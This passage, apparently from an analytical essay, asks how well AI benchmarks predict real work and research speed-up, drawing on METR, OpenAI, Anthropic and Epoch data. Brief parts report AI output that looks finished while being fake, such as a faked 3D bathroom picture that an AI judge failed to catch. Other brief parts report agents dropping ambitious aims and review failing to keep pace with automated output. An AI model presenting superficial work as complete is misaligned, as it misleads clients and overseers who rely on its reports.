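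This would help explain why GPT-6 Astra could set records in mathematics while finishing only a fifth of the projects. The model receives a mathematical problem as text, along with nearly everything it needs to check its answer. It would also explain METR's much shorter time horizons for using a computer by sight. Neither comparison separates computer use from taste or from persistence in improving a design. A better test would have a person operate the software on the agent's instructions and describe the screen to it. If the agent then completed many more projects, computer use would be the bottleneck.

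### Long projects are not the hardest ones

Since the index records how long the professionals took, the Center checked whether it could calculate a time horizon for freelance work. It couldn't, because the calculation requires performance to fall as projects get longer, and the models did about as well on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones, or even slightly better.

The models couldn't do some tasks that take a professional little time, such as transcribing recorded music or playtesting a real-time game. But they could finish some digital art and programming work in minutes that would take a person hours. Their success evidently depended more on the skills a project required than on how long it would take a person.

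This limits what a forecaster can conclude from METR's results. A model with a horizon of one work week on software tasks may be unable to do a half-hour job that depends on hearing. Mistakes could still accumulate on long tasks, because the long projects in the index may happen to need skills that the models have. Comparing short and long projects within one trade would settle whether mistakes accumulate, but the 240 projects cover so many trades that each has few to compare.

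### Why the index still uses human judges

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center tried to replace it with an AI agent. The agent opened both versions of a project in real programs, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center set the agent's threshold so that its verdicts on four earlier systems matched the human average of 3.3%. It then applied the same threshold to two newer models:

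| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it overestimated the two newer models' rates by a factor of two to three. It gave GPT-5.5 a higher rate than the 15.8% that human judges gave Fable 5.

This is probably because checking a project takes many of the same skills as doing it. A judge that has trouble operating a 3D program won't open GPT-5.5's bathroom model and discover that the picture is fake. As models get better at producing work that looks finished, such a judge will overlook more failures, and its old threshold will become unreliable.

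An AI judge can therefore help a developer choose between two versions of a model, but a forecaster shouldn't read its scores as acceptance rates. The judge can do most of the routine comparison while people check a random sample of each new model's projects to correct the overall level of its scores. The Center found that a correction based on last year's models can be off by a factor of three.

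### Predicting the automation rate from a general score

Since human evaluation is so expensive, it would be convenient to predict the automation rate from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of cheaper tests. Five models have both figures. A rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the calculation uses log-odds instead:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the automation rate. Log-odds of zero correspond to 50%, and adding 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of success. The last column shows the rates given by the straight line that best fits the five models.

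| Model | ECI | Automation rate | Log-odds | Rate on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 1.25% | −4.37 | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | 2.5% | −3.66 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 4.17% | −3.14 | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 6.3% | −2.71 | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15.8% | −1.67 | 16.3% |

The line rises by about 0.26 in log-odds for each ECI point, so the odds of completing a project double roughly every 2.7 points. The two measures also rank the five models in the same order. This suggests that general capability may carry over to real work.

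However, a close fit to five points is easy to get and doesn't help much in predicting how the next model will do. A forecaster in early 2026 who had only the first three rows would have fitted a much steeper line, at 0.48 per point, and predicted that a model with Fable 5's ECI would complete about 55% of the projects. The real figure was 15.8%. The forecaster would have correctly expected Fable 5 to do better than its predecessors, but would have overestimated its completion rate by a factor of three and a half.

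The early rates are weak evidence for a slope because they rest on so few successes. Gemini 3 Pro completed three of 240 projects. Allowing for chance in which projects suited it, its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%. Fable 5's 38 successes give a range of about 12% to 21%, which is much narrower relative to its rate.

The line also mixes better models with better software, because GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 worked with stronger harnesses than the first three models did. If the new harnesses alone doubled the odds of success, the slope without that effect would be 0.17 instead of 0.26. Going from Fable 5's success rate to 50% would then take 10 more ECI points instead of 6.5.

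The difficulty is clearer with newer models. Epoch's separate scales for mathematics and software use the same units as the general index, so their scores can go into the same formula as a rough check. For GPT-6 Astra, the formula predicts an automation rate of 22% from its software score of 164, close to the actual 20.8%, and 58% from its mathematics score of 170. This doesn't establish that software skill is the better predictor, because the formula predicts 38% from Claude Fable 5.1's software score of 167, and that model completed only 17.9% of the projects.

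A general score can thus help a forecaster guess which of two model generations will do more freelance work. But the score did not predict whether a model would do 16% or 55% of it, and people had to inspect the projects to find out. Fable 5.2's 41.3% adds a valuable point near the middle of the scale, where a given change in log-odds changes the rate most, but forecasters can't tell from it how hard the remaining 141 projects are.

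### Why other tests of work give higher figures

GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index but did far better on OpenAI's GDPval, in which professionals compare a model's document with one by a human expert from their own occupation, without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert in 70.9% of comparisons.

The choice of work probably explains much of this. GDPval is mostly reports, spreadsheets and presentations, which a model can produce with text and code. The index includes many projects in design, animation and sound. If an employer wants the first draft of a market report, GDPval is closer to the job, and the index would greatly understate the model's usefulness.

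Task length is a less convincing explanation. A project in the index can take much longer to complete than a typical office document, but the models did no worse on the longer projects. Whatever makes these projects hard for AI seems to be present in the short ones too.

Judges' mistakes also affect the scores. When two documents are similar in quality, a judge may prefer the worse one. If this happens in one comparison out of five, a model whose documents are always slightly worse still scores 20%. Such mistakes matter less in the index as long as the AI's work is obviously bad, because few evaluators will take a malformed building for a professional design.

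Preference is also a lower standard than acceptance. A judge can prefer one of two reports and still want a mistake in it corrected before it goes to a client. Epoch's office trial showed that a model can satisfy most of an employer's criteria without finishing any task that the employer would accept unrevised.

OpenAI found that GDPval's AI grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and called the grader "not a full substitute for industry expert graders". That gap is small, but it is an average over many comparisons, so the grader could still consistently favour one new model, as the Center's judge did.

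OpenAI has since moved to a second, internal version of GDPval, which Zvi lists among the tests in OpenAI's November announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its scores are useful for comparing OpenAI's models with one another, but outsiders can't check the tasks or the grading, so employers can't tell how closely the tasks resemble their own.

The everyday tasks that OpenAI's employees give to its models are closer to real use. OpenAI published results on these tasks in November 2026. Naam calculates from them that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Google's figures suggest about nine minutes at the same success rate.

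An 80% success rate is far higher than any automation rate in the index, but it applies to small pieces of work. An employee who asks for a short script knows what it is for, can see within minutes whether it works, and can ask again. Each project in the index requires a complete product for a stranger. If a five-hour project consisted of twenty quarter-hour parts, each with an 80% chance of success, and nobody fixed the failures, the chance of getting every part right would be 0.8^20, or about 1%.

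Real projects don't divide so neatly, and the models' success on the index didn't fall with length as this calculation implies. Still, the calculation shows why both results can be true of one model. An AI system can save an employee time all day and still be unable to take over a project made up of similar-looking steps.

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on the employees' tasks than on the tasks in METR's original set, which are easier to check. People disagree about the reason. The models may lack some ability that messy work requires, or the employees may leave out information that a benchmark writer would have put in the instructions. A firm can reduce the second problem by writing better briefs.

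### Work without an agreed answer

A client who orders a floor plan can check it against the measurements. Some work can't be checked this way, because its value depends on choosing a good question or weighing an argument well. METR included two tasks of this kind in its November 2026 update. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues describe AI capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

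In one task, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers, who do this work themselves, scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A model that reads METR's published work could easily write a plausible proposal with a clear procedure and a scoring rule. But METR needs a test that reveals something its existing tests miss, that models can't easily cheat on, and that is worth the resources it requires. A proposal can be correct in every detail and meet none of these requirements. The zero in the first result is therefore a sign of weak research judgement, which no program could have detected by checking whether the proposed test runs.

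But the designs have improved. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The two findings are compatible if a design can meet a basic standard of competence without being one METR would want to use. The number of useful designs would then stay at zero for years while the designs got better, and might rise quickly once they were good enough. Scores on the Remote Labor Index followed much the same pattern between October 2025 and November 2026.

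The zero therefore does not prove a lasting limit. Forecasters would learn more if the same researchers rated, on a scale, a mix of unlabeled designs by people and by several generations of models. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Each rating takes an expert's time, and experts can reasonably disagree.

The philosophy task is also hard to score because the score for an argument depends on whose opinion counts as right. If a model's answers differ from those of a panel of philosophers, its judgement may be worse, or its answers may still be defensible. Its lower score is better evidence of a weakness if people outside the panel agree with the panel more often than the model does. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and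 wasn't surprised that the models fell short on open-ended work.

Research papers combine checkable engineering with this kind of judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The original authors then assessed what the agents produced. They were unusually well-informed judges because they had already worked on the same questions.

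The agents did all the engineering, but the authors, who were best placed to judge the research, rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure wasn't limited to one developer's model. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge harshly when someone else answers their question differently. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Even so, a test that checked only whether the experiments ran would have counted both projects as successes.

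## Compare scores with productivity in software and AI research

An AI system can save time on average even if an expert would reject some of its work. A programmer who delegates a task to an agent loses only the minutes spent on instructions and checking if the result is useless, but saves nearly all the time the task would have taken if the result is good. Whether delegation saves time overall therefore depends on how often the agent succeeds and how quickly a person can recognise a failure.

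### When delegation saves time

Suppose a task takes a person the time *T*, instructing the AI and checking its result take *c*, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. If a failed attempt is worthless, the person then has to do the whole task, so the expected time with AI is *c* + (1 − *p*) × *T*. Delegation saves time whenever

*c* < *p* × *T*.

This is the earlier rule for checked help, in the case where repairing a bad draft takes as long as doing the task from scratch. For a one-hour task with an even chance of success, using the agent saves time only if instructing it and checking its work take less than 30 minutes. If they take 15, the person spends another 30 minutes on average redoing failures, for a total of 45 minutes per task, which saves a quarter of the working time. The agent's own running time doesn't count as long as the person has something else to do.

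Real checks miss some mistakes. Let *m* be the share of failures that pass the check, and *L* the time each of them costs later. The expected time is then

*c* + (1 − *p*) × ((1 − *m*) × *T* + *m* × *L*).

If the check misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes five hours to fix, the expected time for the one-hour task rises from 45 minutes to 57. If each fix takes six hours, delegation saves almost no time. A check that takes 10 minutes longer but catches every failure would bring the total to 55 minutes, so the longer check saves time only when missed failures take a long time to fix.

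### How often agents succeed at OpenAI and Google

AI developers can estimate *p* from the tasks their researchers give to agents. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI grouped these tasks by how long a person would probably need and used an AI classifier to decide whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage projects.

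The September data counted tasks as successful even when a person had intervened, which happened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An update on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reports how often agents complete tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

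The results behind these averages differ widely between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's update with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others. The last column applies the break-even rule to a task that takes a person one hour.

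| Kind of work | Success rate | Most time worth spending on instructions and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 47 minutes |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 43 minutes |
| Communication | 69% | 41 minutes |
| Analysis | 58% | 35 minutes |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | 26 minutes |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 21 minutes |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | 17 minutes |
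| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% | 15 minutes |

An agent with a high success rate may not save much time. A researcher checking whether an agent has overlooked a problem in a training run may spend almost as long inspecting the run as they would without the agent, and an overlooked problem can waste days of computing. Code that runs finished models fails more often, but a test can reveal many of the failures within minutes.

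The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that Google's own research showed "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development) when the model was released. It adds that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

### Testing Naam's gap between benchmarks and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam considers these data proof that the best-known forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. His 80% horizons are 16 minutes for OpenAI's models and nine minutes for Google's. He compares them with a rule of thumb based on METR's tests, that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extending this rule to the newest models gives horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's and six hours for Google's, which are 33 and 41 times as long as his figures.

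The next table gives a rough check by fitting METR's S-shaped curve to OpenAI's two success rates. The fit treats each task as if its length were the midpoint of its length range on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon on the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
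| 80% horizon on the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's figure, though partly by coincidence, because he first raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. The curve is also consistent with his finding that the 80% horizon has grown slowly. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a rate of doubling about every five months. The slow growth he found is therefore partly a result of choosing an 80% success rate.

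The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the data here, because it lies far below the task lengths that the two success rates cover. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 36, because worse results on long tasks make the curve steeper. Naam presumably also used OpenAI's data on shorter tasks, which would make his estimate more stable.

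Part of the difference comes from the context gap between METR's testers, who are new to a program, and people who know it. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, and that researcher is ten times as fast as METR's testers, Naam's ratios fall from 33 and 41 to about three and four. At a 50% success rate, the reported METR horizon of 40 hours is about 18 times the fitted 2 hours 13 minutes. A tenfold difference in speed would reduce that factor to 1.8, which is within the uncertainty of METR's figure. If researchers are only three times as fast as the testers, a factor of six remains.

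Researchers' choice of tasks could distort the comparison in either direction. OpenAI's September data showed researchers handing over longer and higher-level tasks over the year. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of easy two-hour tasks and 20% of hard ones. If the share of hard tasks rises from a quarter to three quarters, the success rate falls from 65% to 35% even though the agents are as good as before. But researchers also learn which tasks agents usually fail and stop delegating them, which raises the success rate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that changes in which tasks researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March.

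OpenAI could settle this by keeping a few hundred old requests, with the files as they were at the time, and giving them to each new model. The task mix would then stay the same, and experts could judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

Failures on unclear requests are harder to interpret. Counting all of them understates an agent's ability, because it can't be expected to guess an unstated preference. But an agent that acts on a wrong guess, when a good colleague would have asked what the request meant, has a weakness. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may make agents look better than they are, because researchers who give up on a hopeless attempt often leave no clear record of failure.

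Naam is right that a 40-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean AI can take over a researcher's week. The ratio of 33 is much weaker evidence that AI lacks the underlying ability, because it includes the context gap and depends on the chosen success rate. His claim that the gap is growing is better supported. If METR's 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon fitted to OpenAI's tasks doubles every five, the ratio between them nearly doubles in a year.

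### How short horizons can go with large savings

An agent with a 16-minute horizon, Naam's figure for 80% success, can save hours of work because the horizon measures what it can do when nobody corrects its failures. For example, the agent has a 46% chance of completing an OpenAI task that would take a researcher three hours, 11 times the horizon. If instructing the agent and checking its work take 20 minutes, and the researcher does the task whenever the agent fails, the expected time is 117 minutes. The researcher then gets through such tasks 1.5 times as fast.

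The gain is larger if failed attempts are worth repairing. If a repair takes an average of one hour instead of three, the expected time falls to 52 minutes, and the researcher works 3.4 times as fast. OpenAI claims in its September report that it has built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks only because a person directs the system and can step in.

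Researchers can also run several agents at once. By October, OpenAI's researchers used 5.7 agent workdays per person per day, up from 0.5 in May, with a workday defined as eight hours of continuous operation. More than two thirds of them ran at least four agents at the same time on their busiest days. If one person supervises four agents, the time that person has for instructions and checks limits how much work gets done. At 20 minutes per task, a person can supervise at most 24 tasks in an eight-hour day, and fewer if they also repair the failures.

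The cost of the agents can also matter. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents per day in October, and the top 10% by usage each used at least $23,000. For an outside firm that pays $150 an hour for labour, $2,400 would buy 16 hours of human work. An employee who works eight hours a day and uses that much would have to do the work of three people for the firm to break even. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, and its researchers' time is worth more than $150 an hour, so its break-even point should be lower.

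METR makes this comparison using the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents give better value below that budget, and people give better value above it. In the competition to speed up NanoGPT training, people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. The Decoder reports that the agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so these horizons are probably too low for the models of late 2026.

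OpenAI's researchers value their agents highly. In one survey, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. In another, 101 members of the research organisation said what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, someone who gives that answer must believe that agents raise each person's output by at least two thirds, since 60% of the team with agents would have to produce at least as much as the whole team without them. The trade is hypothetical, so the answers show how useful the agents seem to researchers but don't measure the researchers' output.

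### How much faster Anthropic makes progress

Faster work on individual tasks doesn't necessarily speed up AI research as a whole. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week study of whether faster work had sped up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, data on training and computing power, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees.

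In the main published result, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

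METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of this acceleration, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would raise the pace by a factor of about 1.6.

Some of the evidence for that share is indirect. The scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that hiring, new data or a single discovery could have started it but not sustained it for a year. Researchers told METR that they now try many ideas at once by handing them to Claude. In polls and interviews reported by The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated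 that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

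The redactions matter because the published evidence comes mainly from an index that, like Epoch's, has no natural unit. METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and with some models left out, and almost every version still gave a factor of about two. These checks make it less likely that an odd test or model produced the result, but they don't show that a ten-point gain in 2026 is as large an advance as one in 2024.

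Toby Ord thinks the index shows less acceleration than METR reports. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress was 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of this smaller acceleration, it makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. He may be right, but outsiders can't see the redacted evidence, so they can't use it to choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

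Naam summarises a different explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because developers also spend money on staff, data and experiments. The two explanations may overlap. If Anthropic spends more on running its own agents, an economist can count that as a larger input while METR counts the result as help from AI. Separating them would require knowing how much progress the same money would have bought without agents.

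Anthropic may also have been catching up with other companies, since its acceleration looks smaller when METR compares its models with theirs instead of with its own earlier ones. According to iXBT, OpenAI has reported a pace of 16.4 index points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, although the time OpenAI's agents spent working grew elevenfold between May and October. But OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer for safety reasons, which may have hidden part of a speed-up.

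Anthropic now claims an acceleration as large as METR's estimate. It had set a threshold at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said it had not reached that threshold, but in its latest filing for a stock market listing it says it has, based partly on what it expects from its next models. The claim doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate, because both rest on Anthropic's internal data.

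AI help probably speeds up Anthropic's research by more than a few percent, and most published estimates are consistent with a speedup of 1.3 to 1.7 times. That range applies to progress on tasks that are easy to grade. Progress is uneven even on those tasks, and METR found that improvement in mathematics scores had not sped up much.

### What trials and surveys of programmers show

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems because researchers randomly choose which tasks a developer may do with AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

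The break-even rule may explain the slowdown. The developers knew their projects well, so *T* was short, while an agent new to the project needed long instructions and careful checking. For a later experiment, METR (2025) chose 18 issues from two of the projects as broadly representative of the trial. These issues had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and one project contained 8 million lines of code. On such issues, an agent with a low success rate could easily take up more time than it saved. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' mistaken impression of it is still a good reason to doubt self-reports.

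METR repeated the trial with newer models and concluded in February 2026 that AI now probably speeds up such work. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the design unreliable because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks, expecting AI to speed up that work and not wanting to do it without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the others, the trial would show no effect if the developer withheld those five.

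Developers also began to run several agents at once. For example, three tasks might each take 90 minutes by hand and two hours with an agent. If the agents run at the same time, the developer finishes four and a half hours of work in two hours, but a trial that times each task would record each one as taking a third longer with AI.

Surveys avoid both problems but depend on people's impressions. METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is that large. However, the workers were using AI from early 2026, and current tools probably have a larger effect than those did.

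Records of finished code are more objective. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that had been accepted by June 2026 into Codex, OpenAI's public programming tool, and focused on 41 core contributors. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer who knew the code and worked without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8.2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026. Nobody can do that much alone in a day, so AI almost certainly helped, unless the estimates are far too high.

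The share a year earlier was 2.0%, or about two of only 101 working days. In the third quarter of 2025, with four times as many days, it was 0.7%. The rise therefore looks real, though its exact size is uncertain. For a typical change, the highest of the three time estimates was two and a half times the lowest.

Epoch treats even a correct estimate as an upper limit on the time saved. Suppose an engineer uses AI to add a feature in two hours that would have taken 20 by hand. The estimate implies a saving of 18 hours. But without AI the engineer might have skipped the feature and spent the two hours fixing a small bug. The gain is how much more the feature is worth than the bug fix, which could be very little. Longer code isn't necessarily more valuable, and people are more likely to write things that nobody would have paid for when code is easy to produce.

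### Why the remaining human steps limit the gain

A team's slowest step can limit its output. Suppose programmers write 10 changes a week, and their colleagues have time to review 13. If AI raises the number written by 180%, to 28, the team can release only the 13 that get reviewed, an increase of 30%. The other 15 join a queue that grows every week. A better coding model would not increase releases until the team finds more time for review or an AI system takes over part of it.

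Extra code can also make review harder. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated researchers can produce far more code, experiments and decisions than people can examine. If reviewers then check each change less carefully, they miss more mistakes, and *m* × *L* in the break-even formula rises. Repairing those mistakes later would offset some of the apparent gain in coding. OpenAI's researchers likewise told the company that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of time to correct.

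In AI research, testing an idea for improving a model requires experiments, which use computing power that is limited even at the largest companies. Even if every researcher could prepare ten times as many experiments, someone would still have to choose which ones to run. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. The company links this to the use of agents but adds that its computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

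People made most of these decisions in 2026. High-level planning made up a very small part of the text that OpenAI's agents produced in August. The researchers who pretrained GPT-6 Astra said that people came up with all its central ideas and that models helped carry them out. Some of them said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra together with Codex, and one said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

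The two research projects that Kirgis and colleagues gave to agents show that having ideas isn't enough to do open-ended research. The team spent more than a hundred hours studying the agents' logs. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed directions the original authors found impressive, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. Each had six days and thousands of dollars, and each stopped with over half its budget for running the model unspent.

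The agents also reviewed their own papers and found many of the faults that the authors later criticised, but they added caveats to the findings instead of trying another approach. A researcher who supervises such an agent can skip most of the programming, but still has to notice when a promising idea failed because of bad data and insist on a better test. The authors knew that AI had written the papers, which may have influenced their judgement, but the logs independently record the unspent budgets and abandoned aims.

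Amdahl's law shows how such steps could reconcile the 12-fold productivity that Anthropic's staff report with a much smaller speed-up in overall progress. Suppose AI makes a share of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. That share has to be about 41% for research as a whole to run 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that share instantly, research would run only 1.7 times as fast. This calculation assumes the 12-fold figure is accurate, and self-reports have been badly wrong before. If the true gain on each task is smaller, AI has to help with a larger share of the work to produce the same overall speed-up.

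The share isn't fixed, because agents can also take over steps that used to delay researchers. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got better at finding the faults in experiments, and one team stopped holding them. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating over the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the study and isn't confident. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, which suggests that the limits differ between companies or that the companies measure them differently.

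Chan and colleagues recommend that developers record how researchers divide their time, how many researchers there are, and what share of spending goes to computing instead of people. If agents write most of the code but researchers spend the saved hours on review, the benefit of better coding will soon run out. If review time also falls and experiments still lead to better models, AI has begun to remove the limits that held back earlier gains. A coding benchmark could show the same score in both cases.

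## How a persistent weakness should change a timeline

AI agents took on longer research tasks in 2026 but still learned little from one job to the next. Forecasters who accept both facts can disagree by decades about when AI will do most office work, because they disagree about what the weakness implies. Four questions help to work out how much it should change a forecast:

1. Does the milestone require the missing ability?
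2. Is the ability improving on a test that measures it?
3. Is there a workaround, and what does it cost?
4. How likely was the weakness to last this long under each view of its cause?

### When a missing ability matters

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week. The system would have to collect receipts from different websites, email people for missing invoices and send the form to the tax office, but it wouldn't have to remember last year's return. He also gave even odds that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. If models don't get better at retaining what they learn, the 2032 date should move much later, while the 2028 date should hardly change.

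People disagree about whether automating AI research requires such learning. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt guessed that AI would take over all AI research before it could match the best people at learning from few examples. According to Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei thinks the lack of humanlike learning probably doesn't matter. A forecaster who is unsure should estimate the probability that this kind of learning is required.

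A test of the ability needs to detect small gains. METR's count of useful test designs failed to do this, staying at zero while the designs improved. The 2026 benchmarks of continual learning can detect such gains, but they don't yet cover enough model generations to show a trend.

A milestone can arrive while the weakness remains if there is a workaround. In the earlier bookkeeping example, a system that kept notes still made 64 mistakes in its first year. If each mistake costs $50 to find and correct, they cost the firm $3,200 a year, far less than a bookkeeper's salary. At $2,000 per mistake, they cost $128,000, and the firm would do better to keep its bookkeeper. Greenblatt expects developers to find more general workarounds, such as building many practice environments, using more computing power where feedback is scarce, and teaching a skill once to a model that then runs in many copies.

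### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a milestone requires an ability that AI models lack, and a forecaster starts with even odds on whether present methods will close the gap or a new method is needed. If present methods are enough, each new generation of models has a 30% chance of showing no gain on a good test. If a new method is needed, that chance is 80%.

Bayes' rule says how to update these odds:

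new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a new method is necessary) / (chance of the evidence if present methods are enough).

A generation without a gain multiplies the odds in favour of "needs a new method" by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Three such generations multiply them by about 19, so even odds become 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

To turn this into a timeline, the forecaster also needs the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030 under each view. If that chance is 60% when present methods are enough and 15% when a new method is needed, the forecast starts at 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 15% = 37.5%. After three generations without a gain, it falls to 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 15%, or about 17%.

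The forecast falls much less if the milestone may not require the ability. If there is an even chance that it does, half the weight in the forecast goes to the case where the probability stays at 60% whether or not the weakness persists. The even chance can also account for a workaround. For example, if there is a 70% chance that the milestone requires the ability and a 30% chance that a workaround replaces it, the chance that the milestone depends on fixing the weakness is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

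| Evidence from three generations | "Needs a new method" | Milestone by 2030 if it requires the ability | Milestone by 2030 if it has an even chance of requiring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 37.5% | 49% |
| No gain in any | 95% | 17% | 39% |
| A gain in one | 67% | 30% | 45% |
| A gain in all three | 2% | 59% | 59% |

A model generation has a 70% chance of showing a gain if present methods are enough and a 20% chance if they aren't, so each generation with a gain multiplies the odds that present methods are enough by 3.5. Steady gains raise the forecast to about 59%. They can't raise it above 60%, because even a forecaster who is certain that present methods will close the gap has other reasons to doubt the date.

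The 15% for a new method is invented, but one forecaster's guess leads to a similar figure. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* quotes Kokotajlo as putting the chance of a breakthrough such as online learning at "maybe like 8%/yr", and as expecting superhuman programmers a year or two after it. If the milestone comes two years after the breakthrough, the breakthrough has to happen by the end of 2028. The chance of that, counting from the end of 2026, is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%. If the delay is only one year, the chance is about 22%.

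### Why three generations are not three separate tests

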